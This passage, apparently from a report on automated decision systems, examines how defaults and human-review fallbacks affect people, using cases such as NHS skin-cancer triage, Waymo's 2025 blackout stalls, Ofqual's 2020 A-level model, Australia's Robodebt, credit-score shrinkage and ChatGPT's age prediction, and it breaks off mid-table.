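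NICE accepts part of this argument. Its *Equality impact assessment* notes that cancers in these groups are often found late and that patients have a higher risk of death even when diagnosed at the same stage. But the waiting-list figures mainly concern the decision to refer someone urgently, which comes before DERM. They don't show how accurate a second reader is when given a photograph and DERM's result. And because the reader can only add to the cancers DERM finds, low accuracy makes the review less useful but not dangerous. The argument is stronger for lesions on the palms and soles, because DERM does not assess them and the patient depends entirely on the clinician.

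The company is also concerned that the hours clinicians spend checking DERM's discharges are not available for patients on non-urgent lists, some of whom have undetected cancer. The rule on darker skin appears to take up little of this time. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* puts the patients affected at about 2 to 4 percent, or 200 to 400 at a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals. The company calls NICE's caution "understandable", but also tells hospitals that the recommendation is only guidance, which they can consider locally. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, its chief executive, Daly, points out that DERM's certification already allows it to discharge patients of every skin type.

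#### Where the rule stands in 2026

NICE last reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), updated at the same time, still describes the evidence on black and brown skin as limited. NICE cannot recommend DERM for routine use without better evidence on this, so the company has a strong reason to collect it.

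By October 2026, 25 NHS trusts in England were using DERM. Stanciuc reported that month that all 18 trusts in the South East would start using it that autumn, covering another 9 million people. The company estimates that DERM is right 99.5 percent of the time when it rules out cancer. That figure is high partly because few referred patients have cancer, so discharging every referred patient would be right about 94 percent of the time.

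The rule also depends on how staff classify a patient's skin. It covers types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 for the palest skin to 6 for the darkest. NICE's committee said the evidence came mainly from types 1 to 3, so patients with type 4 skin may get neither well-tested software nor a guaranteed second reader. Experts advised the committee that future studies should measure skin colour with an instrument instead of using the scale.

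Measuring skin colour better won't show how often DERM is wrong if clinicians' opinions are treated as the correct answers. In one of the main studies, a single dermatologist's diagnosis counted as the correct answer for every lesion that wasn't biopsied. If dermatologists are less accurate on darker skin, as the company argues, DERM could miss the same cancers they do and be marked correct.

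## When cases wait for review

The earlier loan example assumed that every review takes five days, but a real wait depends on how many other cases are in the queue.

### Why waits grow sharply near full capacity

Suppose the lender's officers can review 100 cases a day between them. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is:

average time in days = 1 / (100 − cases arriving per day)

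| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

Going from 80 cases a day to 99 adds 24 percent to the officers' work but makes the average time 20 times as long. Cases arrive unevenly, and officers can't use a quiet morning to review files that haven't come in yet, so every busy spell leaves a backlog that shrinks only as fast as spare capacity allows. If 20 extra cases arrive one day, officers who normally receive 80 clear them in about a day, while those who normally receive 99 need about 20 days. Everyone who applies in the meantime waits longer.

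At 100 or more arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows without limit. At 110 a day, the backlog reaches 300 cases after 30 days, and a new applicant then waits about three days.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary randomly and that all cases join one queue, which the officers clear as if they were a single fast reviewer. Actual waits will differ from the formula's figures because real offices don't fit these assumptions exactly, but in most queues with some randomness, waits rise steeply near full capacity. A manager who keeps reviewers busy 99 percent of the time may look efficient while applicants wait far longer than necessary.

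In the loan example, group B's applicants join this queue more often, because the officers review 40 percent of their cases and only 10 percent of group A's. With 80 arrivals a day, the delay averaged over all applicants in each group is 0.005 days for group A and 0.02 for group B, which hardly matters. With 99 arrivals a day, it is 0.1 days for group A and 0.4 for group B. The deferral gap is still 30 percentage points, but group B's average delay is 20 times as long as with 80 arrivals.

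Sending more of one group's cases to review also delays the other group's. If the lender raises its threshold and sends the officers four more of group A's cases each day, arrivals might go from 95 to 99. The average time then rises from 0.2 days to one day for everyone in the queue, including group B's applicants, whose files haven't changed.

Public services create similar queues when they check people against official records. The UK's EU Settlement Scheme let EU citizens living in the country by the end of 2020 apply to stay after Brexit. The Home Office checked applicants' tax and benefit records automatically, using fixed residence rules rather than machine learning. Applicants whose records didn't show the five years normally needed for permanent status could send documents, like bank statements, for a caseworker to assess. Carers, students and people supported by a partner can live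 in a country for years with little tax or benefit record. Gaps in their records meant paperwork and a wait, even if the caseworker then granted the status.

Cases are least likely to arrive independently when people most need the fallback, because a single event can make thousands of ordinary cases unusual at once. Suppose officers can decide 100 cases a day and normally receive 80. If they receive 480 one day, they finish it with 380 undecided cases and need another 19 days to clear them, assuming arrivals return to 80 a day.

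### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The worker advises the car but doesn't drive it.

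Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that their requests for confirmation created a backlog. In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

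Waymo normally needs few remote workers because each reply takes seconds and the cars resolve most requests themselves before a worker answers. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company said it had about 70 workers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. If the same number were working during the blackout and had helped only San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars in the affected area. One worker can handle that many cars when requests are rare, but not when many arrive at once.

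Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and the company notes that some were due to ordinary traffic. Someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

Much of the burden fell on people who had not chosen to ride in a Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency agencies, describes one stalled car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to let other crews in. The agencies also recorded seven incidents in which stalled cars blocked public transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

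Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day, also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold.

The agencies acknowledge that they can't fully separate the cars' effect from the blackout's. They also think their records miss many incidents, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Still, hardly any of this harm would show up in an error rate, because a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then crosses safely has made no crossing error.

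Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo later blamed the backlog. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so workers might have needed to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in order of arrival.

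Unlike a waiting loan application, a stationary car also seems likely to lengthen the queue, because it adds to congestion, which can confuse other cars and produce more requests. What a car does while it waits therefore matters a lot. Before the blackout, Smith had argued that pausing in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should count against a car's claim to be fully self-driving.

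Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request confirmation less often. The company said it had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. In effect, it lowered the threshold and raised coverage during blackouts, which reduces waiting but means cars make more crossings without human confirmation.

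How much safety this gives up depends on how good the remote workers are, and they make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker.

### What regulators learned in 2026

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized for the disruption. SFCTA reports that the company would not disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or its ratio of remote workers to cars in operation. Markey's office asked seven self-driving companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to answer. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how close a company's reviewers are to full capacity on a normal day, or how large a shock would overwhelm them.

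California's rules now limit some of the waits. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department issued its first draft of the rules in August 2024, so they were not simply a response to the blackout.

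Companies must also report every "immobilization". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), this means a car stuck in a traffic lane that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote worker and then drives on doesn't count, so over 96 percent of the 1,593 stops in December would go unreported under this rule. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. Waymo released the December figures voluntarily.

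Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. The mayor then asked the state to require proof that robotaxi fleets can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

In August, state officials approved Waymo's expansion into more of California after asking about its procedures for major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejects the objection as outside the scope of the review, because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on public roads.

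A storm caused the next stoppage. In November, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets.

### When the reviewers have no time left

Reviewers' time is limited in most organizations, as it is in NHS dermatology. An organization can keep the queue from growing by giving reviewers only as many cases as they can handle and applying a default rule to the rest. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for testing such systems. It contains a million artificial bank account applications, generated from real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts.

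In the simplest system tested, a model gives each application a fraud score and ranks the applications in a batch from highest to lowest score. The system automatically declines the top 5 percent, sends the next applications to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts reach capacity, and accepts the rest. If a batch has 5,000 applications and the analysts can review 1,000, the system declines 250, sends 1,000 to the analysts and accepts 3,750 without human review.

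The threshold for review therefore depends on how many other people apply. If the batch doubles to 10,000 and the analysts can still review only 1,000, the system declines 500 and accepts 8,500. An application that would have ranked 1,000th in the smaller batch might now rank 2,000th and be accepted without review. Nobody waits longer, but the bank probably misses more fraud. If the system refused unreviewed applications by default, the staff shortage would harm honest applicants instead.

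Alves and colleagues also compared false-positive rates, meaning how often the system declines honest applicants, for people under 50 and people aged 50 or over. They divided the lower rate by the higher one, so 1 would mean equal rates. Models trained on this data tend to have a higher false-positive rate for the older group.

| Who decides | Cost of errors | Ratio of false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|
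| Model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| Mixed team, random assignment | 746–768 | 0.29–0.30 |
| Mixed team, matched to cases | 765–789 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Biased team, random assignment | 712–736 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Biased team, matched to cases | 682–714 | 0.23–0.26 |

(The ranges cover different batch sizes and review capacities, and for the mixed team different levels of staff absence. "Matched" means that a second model predicted each analyst's errors and the system assigned the whole batch to keep their expected cost low.)

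With the model alone, honest older applicants were about three times as likely to be declined as younger ones. Adding a mixed team of analysts, with cases assigned at random, cut the cost of errors by 16 to 19 percent but slightly widened the age gap. Matching analysts to cases narrowed the gap a little at best.

The team with the lowest cost in the table is one that Alves and colleagues designed to be unfair to older customers. With that team, older applicants were about four times as likely to be wrongly declined, yet a bank that looked only at the cost of errors would choose it. The cost formula partly hides this unfairness because it counts one missed fraud as heavily as about 19 honest applicants turned away.

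Real analysts may behave differently, and Alves and colleagues warn that their simulation can exaggerate bias. Within the simulation, though, extra review capacity did little for fairness: the ratio stayed at about 0.3 when the randomly assigned mixed team could review half of all applications instead of a fifth.

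## Defaults that fill in the missing information

An organization can avoid both a queue and a blanket refusal by filling in the missing fact with an average or a value from another source, then deciding the case as if that value were the real one. This is still a default rule, because nobody examines the case individually. People with missing data gain if the substitute tends to make them look better than the real value would, and lose if it tends to make them look worse.

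### Small classes in England's 2020 A-levels

In March 2020, the UK government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains how a statistical model turned this information into results.

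For a large class, the model replaced the missing exam results with the school's own history. It predicted the share of pupils who would reach each grade:

predicted share = past share + r × (share expected from this year's pupils − share expected from past pupils)

The expected shares depend on pupils' results in earlier exams. The value r is the proportion of pupils with such results on record, either this year or in past years, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's example, 19.7 percent of a school's past pupils had achieved a top grade (A or A-star). This year's pupils had better earlier results, which raised the prediction to 22.7 percent. The class had 35 pupils, so the first eight in the teachers' ranking provisionally got top grades, whatever grades the teachers had estimated for them.

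A model like this has little to go on if a school enters four pupils a year, since one unusual pupil can change the school's record. Ofqual therefore relied more on teachers' estimates as numbers fell. It measured the size of a class by combining this year's pupils with all the past pupils in its data:

size = 1 / (0.5 / pupils this year + 0.5 / past pupils)

If the size was 5 or less, the class kept its teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model decided. In between, Ofqual blended the two:

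weight on teachers' grades = (15 − size) / 10

Suppose teachers would give top grades to 60 percent of a class and the model would give them to 30 percent:

| Pupils this year | Pupils in the past three years | Size | Weight on teachers' grades | Share with top grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 0% | 30% |
| 30 | 2 | 3.75 | 100% | 60% |

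Under the small-class rule for 2020 A-level grades, if a school had three years of steady entries in a subject, only classes of three or fewer kept their teachers' grades in full, and a class of ten got no benefit. A large class could also qualify if the subject was new to the school. Lenon (2020), in *A-level Results 2020*, instead described the rule as covering schools with fewer than six pupils, or fewer than 16 for a blend of teachers' grades and statistical predictions.

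#### Why teachers' grades were higher

If Ofqual had accepted every teacher's estimate, 37.7 percent of A-level grades would have been top grades, up from 25.2 percent in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Every year some pupils have a bad day, so predictions that were reasonable for each pupil added up to an implausible national result.

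Ofqual expected this before it received any estimates. It considered marking larger classes more severely to offset the generosity to small ones, but decided this would be unfair to pupils in the larger classes and let the national total rise instead. In a simulation where teachers moved 30 percent of pupils up a grade, the rule added 0.9 percentage points to the share of top grades.

The effect was much larger in some subjects. In 2020, top grades were 19.7 points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in maths. Of the schools that entered pupils for Latin, 72 percent had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9 percent for maths. Ofqual's decision protected pupils in large classes from extra marking down, but they still had to compete for university places against pupils with more generous grades.

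#### Which schools had small classes

Private schools, which Ofqual calls independent schools, had more small classes. Channel 4 FactCheck (2020) cites estimates by the research group FFT Education Datalab that private schools entered an average of 9.4 pupils per A-level subject, compared with 11 in state schools run by local authorities and 33 in sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools also offer more subjects that attract few pupils, such as music and modern languages. In Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020), Geoff Barton, who led a school leaders' union, said that state schools have less funding for small groups.

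The model lowered 39 percent of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2 percent. After a public outcry, Ofqual announced on 17 August, four days after results day, that every pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) makes it possible to compare the results before and after this change:

| School type | Entries that kept teachers' grades because of class size | Top grades, 2019 | Top grades under the model, 2020 | Final top grades, 2020 |
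|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.3% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Comprehensive or middle | 5.4% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Academy | 4.4% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Selective state school | 1.9% | 36.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| Sixth-form college | 0.6% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

(Academies are state-funded schools that local authorities don't run.)

Among these five types of school, top grades rose more under the model where more pupils were in very small classes. They rose by 5.4 points at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges.

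The full exemption explains only part of the rise at independent schools. When Ofqual dropped the model, the share of top grades among these schools' non-exempt entries rose by about 13 points. If the 8.3 percent of entries in very small classes had gained as much from keeping their teachers' grades, they would account for about one point of the 5.4-point rise. Blended grades probably account for some of the rest. The independent-school pupils of 2020 may also have been stronger than those of 2019, as Channel 4 FactCheck notes. Academies benefited from the exemption too, with 13,028 entries in very small classes compared with 8,242 at independent schools, but they are a much larger group.

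Ofqual's formula contained nothing about fees, but it depended on class size, which differs between private and state schools. Ofqual told Channel 4 that the model did not distinguish between types of school and so had no bias for or against any of them. Channel 4 concluded that Ofqual could have foreseen the result. It also acknowledged that applying the model to tiny classes might have penalized their pupils, including those at special schools and new schools.

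Private schools' lead over comprehensives in top grades grew from 23.8 points in 2019 to 26.6 under the model, and to 27.7 in the final results after the model was dropped. One reason is that private schools had more pupils close to a top grade, so generous marking lifted more of them to one. At grade C or above, the final results rose by 14.2 points in comprehensives and only 8.6 in private schools, where most pupils already reached that grade.

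#### Later analyses

*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared teachers' grades with exam results from 2018 and 2019, holding pupils' earlier results and other characteristics constant. Teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average, and the gap was only slightly larger in private schools and small classes. Apart from earlier results, all the school and pupil characteristics studied explained less than 1 percent of the variation in A-level grades.

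This is good evidence that private-school teachers were hardly more generous than others. But it doesn't test the small-class rule. That rule would have favoured private schools even if every teacher had been equally generous, because fewer private-school pupils' grades went through the full model.

The effect on poorer pupils depends on the grade. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the gap between teachers' and calculated grades was larger for better-off pupils at A and A-star, but larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. Whittaker's *Exams 2020* (2020) reports that Ofqual's fuller analysis found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged pupils in either the model's grades or the final ones. The analysis did find 6,300 possibly inflated results, mostly at private schools, in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16.

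### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an automated rule rather than machine learning, filled gaps in people's records in a way that worked against them. From 2015 to 2019, the government tried to recover overpayments by comparing the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with tax office data. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data covered longer periods, often a whole year. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the system assumed that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

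Take a simplified benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $200. (All amounts here are in Australian dollars.) A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. The worker earns nothing in that time and correctly receives the full $600 each fortnight. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, and the system spreads this over all 26 fortnights:

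assumed earnings = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

assumed benefit = $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × ($600 − $200) = $5,200

The annual total and the average are correct, but the formula wrongly assigns half the year's wages to fortnights in which the worker had none. The same formula would be accurate for a colleague who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight. To disprove the debt, the worker has to show when the wages came in, which might mean finding payslips from years earlier, since the scheme examined payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

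Averaging can also err in a recipient's favour. Suppose someone receives the benefit all year and earns $400 every second fortnight. The correct payment alternates between $500 and $600, for a total of $14,300. Averaging the earnings gives $200 a fortnight, which wouldn't reduce the benefit, so the calculated total is $15,600. Robodebt's purpose was to find overpayments, so an error in this direction would not have led to a payment, although errors in the other direction led to debts.

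Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people who didn't work standard full-time hours. It was a particular problem for students because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. A student who works full-time over the summer and claims a benefit during term could look like someone with a steady job. The default therefore did most harm to people with irregular earnings, who will always make up many of the recipients of benefits for people in and out of work.

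#### The inquiry and the compensation

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaging. The trade publication Mortgage Business reports that by then the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), it wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

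The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It also heard that officials had ignored advice questioning the scheme's legality. Prime Minister Albanese noted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that the inquiry concluded that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

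In 2020, the government agreed to a first settlement worth $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with $112 million in compensation. The class action's lawyers later appealed because that settlement had not taken account of what the inquiry uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a second settlement of $548.5 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. The default was supposed to save public money, but the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total, far more than it recovered.

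The payments could have reduced recipients' current benefits, because a lump sum can count as income. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to prevent this (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The law also exempts the payments from tax, and recipients should get them before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The payout to the company that financed the case is still in dispute. In August, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company had appealed.

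### Thin credit files

Lenders also use averages to fill gaps, though less visibly. A person with one credit card and a year of history has a thin file, and a credit score based on it is a noisy measure of how likely they are to repay. A careful lender gives a noisy score less weight and relies more on what it knows about similar applicants. Blattner and Nelson model lenders this way. With a single score, their formula reduces to:

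estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of true creditworthiness / (variance of true creditworthiness + variance of the score's error)

As the score gets noisier, w gets smaller and the estimate moves closer to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Shrinkage gives the lender the most accurate estimates overall, but it treats strong and weak applicants differently.

Suppose the applicants in a group have an average creditworthiness of 620 points, with a standard deviation of 50. If the score's typical error is 25 points, w is 0.8. If the error is 55 points, w is about 0.45. (This is 2.2 times as large, the difference that Blattner and Nelson estimate between minority and other mortgage applicants.) Without a score, w is 0. Consider a strong applicant whose true creditworthiness is 700 and a weak one at 560, and assume that any score they have happens to be exactly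 right:

| | Lender's estimate with a precise score | With a noisy score | With no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant (700) | 684 | 656 | 620 |
| Weak applicant (560) | 572 | 593 | 620 |

If the lender approves applicants above 660, the strong applicant gets a loan with a precise score but not with a noisy one, and the weak applicant is rejected in every column. If the cutoff is 580, the strong applicant always gets a loan, and the weak applicant gets one if the score is noisy or missing. Poor information therefore hurts strong applicants when their group's average is below the cutoff, and helps weak applicants when it is above.

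The last column applies to the roughly one in eight American adults who, by Kambara and Luce's estimate, have no usable score. A lender that relied entirely on such scores couldn't tell the strong applicants in this group from the weak ones.

#### What Blattner and Nelson measured

Blattner and Nelson used credit records covering 50 million Americans. They measured accuracy as the chance that a score ranks someone who repays above someone who defaults. Accuracy was 72 percent for people with one or two accounts and 85 percent for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as other applicants to have only one or two accounts. Differences in the amount of information in people's files, their past defaults and the types of loan they held explained about half of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants.

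Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded defaults. The economists suspected that some had borrowed from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file.

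Blattner and Nelson estimated how much lenders know about applicants by studying borrowers whom a bank would normally have narrowly refused. To find them, they used government exams that check whether banks lend enough in lower-income areas. Banks approve more loans shortly before these exams, so the extra borrowers are likely to be borderline cases. If lenders' information were worthless, these borrowers would default about as often as other borrowers. The more their default rate exceeds everyone else's, the better the lender's information must be at separating good risks from bad.

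Borderline minority borrowers defaulted 6.9 percent of the time, and other borderline borrowers defaulted 6.3 percent of the time. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, borderline minority borrowers should have defaulted less often than the others. These rates are therefore no evidence of a stricter standard, but a uniform standard can still produce unequal errors when the lender has worse information about one group.

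The model's estimates fit the case in which the group's average is below the cutoff. Lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants. Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals were more common for minority applicants, but the difference between the groups was greater for refusals. Making scores equally precise for both groups would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points, which would close about half of the approval gap.

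For low-income applicants, equally precise scores would raise approvals by only 0.8 points. With better information, lenders would also identify and reject more applicants who were bad risks.

Blattner and Nelson also estimated that wrongful refusals would become even more unequal if lenders had only the credit score, without information such as an applicant's income relative to debts. This supports asking thin-file applicants for other evidence instead of relying on an average, although gathering it takes time and effort.

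These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that competition leaves lenders with no excess profit. The data also came mainly from people refinancing a mortgage, and the economists had to infer race from names and addresses. The finding that scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants is more reliable because it comes from comparing scores with later defaults.

Shrinkage can also perpetuate itself. A person who is refused a loan can't use it to build a repayment record, so their file stays thin and the next lender again relies on the average. Blattner and Nelson warn that better scoring methods alone may not solve this, because the missing information is about loans that were never made.

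#### Choosing a different substitute

Sparse data helped private-school pupils in England, while it hurt casual workers in Australia and people with short credit histories in the United States. The main difference was what each system used in place of the missing data. For schools without past results in a subject, Ofqual considered using the national spread of grades, in which 25.2 percent were top grades in 2019, or the average for similar schools. Either option would have been much like the way lenders treat people with short credit histories.

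Using the national spread of grades for a school with no past pupils would have lowered grades for a typical private-school class, since 43.3 percent of private schools' grades in 2019 were top grades. It would have raised them for a class at a further education college, where only 12.3 percent were. An average of similar schools would have left private schools better off than the national spread, so a regulator that decided to use an average would still have had to choose which schools to include. Ofqual rejected both options because they would have treated a school with no past pupils very differently from a school with one past pupil.

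## Defaults that restrict people until they prove their age or identity

Robodebt treated people as debtors until they produced payslips to show otherwise. Age and identity checks often work the same way, whether they control a chatbot, an AI security tool or a food ration. If the system doubts that someone is old enough, or is who they claim to be, it restricts them until they supply evidence. For a person who is entitled to access, the expected cost is:

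expected cost = chance that the system doubts them × (effort of proving it + chance that the proof fails × cost of staying restricted)

A model's error rate measures only how often the model is wrong. The burden of an error also depends on the person and on the fallback. An adult with a passport and a good phone camera might prove their age or identity in a minute, while someone without documents might never be able to.

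### ChatGPT's under-18 default

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would start estimating whether users were under 18. The announcement followed a wave of news stories and lawsuits that accused chatbots of playing a role in teenagers' suicides, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Users get the under-18 version if the system has low confidence or incomplete information about their age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) explains that the company puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when its principles conflict. The company conceded that asking adults for ID was a "privacy compromise" but thought it worthwhile.

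The system went live in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the model uses, including the account's age, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. An adult who opened an account yesterday is a low-data case because the model has little behaviour to assess, so the default probably affects new users most. It could also restrict adults whose habits resemble a young person's, such as a tutor who asks about school maths every afternoon.

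The under-18 version limits content including graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes an expanded version from August, which adds study tools and can redirect users who seem to be taking shortcuts with their homework. An adult placed in the under-18 version by mistake loses some content and may find the homework reminders annoying, but can still use ChatGPT for most purposes.

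Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. If that figure already includes the default, the model confidently classified these minors as adults, and a rule for doubtful cases does not protect them. The harm also depends on what the adult version contains. OpenAI was planning to let it produce erotic content. Its council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan, which the company then delayed.

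There is no comparable figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were put in the teen version and worried about what getting out would mean for their privacy, but an error rate can't be calculated from complaints. Even a low rate could affect many people, because adults probably outnumber minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. If the system misjudges 12 percent of them, 12 get the adult version and 88 get the restricted one. If it also misjudges 5 percent of the adults, 45 adults are restricted, making up about a third of the users in the restricted version. At 10 percent, adults would be just over half.

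#### Getting out of the teen version

OpenAI said in January that adults wrongly placed in the teen version of ChatGPT would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age", by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users can now verify their age at any time if a new prediction moves them from the adult version to the teen one. For others, the option "varies by account", so an adult placed in the teen version from the start may not have it.

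Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account. An adult who succeeds therefore has to do so only once, but one who objects to sending their face or passport to a third party will stay restricted.

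Whether the restriction is worth this trouble depends on how well it protects teenagers. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation. Some protections worked, but a tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, discussed hurting herself for 15 minutes without the parent being alerted. Conversations of up to an hour on self-harm or hiding an eating disorder produced no alerts either. Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes this. That would make mistakes about adults much more serious, because an adult whose age the system doubted would have no access to ChatGPT at all.

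### Facial age estimates and the grey zone

A selfie can lead to another estimate, since software may guess the person's age from their face. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports the results of an Australian government trial of age estimation that included Persona and 12 other companies. The trial ran more than 27,000 tests on facial images, mostly of school pupils. Persona's average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across different groups of people.

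An average error of two years matters much more for a 17-year-old than for a 40-year-old. Systems usually handle this with a buffer, a range of estimated ages around the limit where they don't rely on the estimate. For a limit of 18, a website might admit people who look 21 or older, refuse those who look under 15, and ask everyone in between for further proof. According to the trial, the buffer extends about two to three years on either side of the limit.

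Suppose the limit is 16 and a system's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, which is close to the spread that the trial found among teenagers. The operator can accept anyone with an estimated age of 16, or add a three-year buffer and require an estimated 19:

| True age | Fails the face check with a cutoff of 16 | Fails with a cutoff of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 66% | 95% |
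| 17 | 34% | 79% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 1% |

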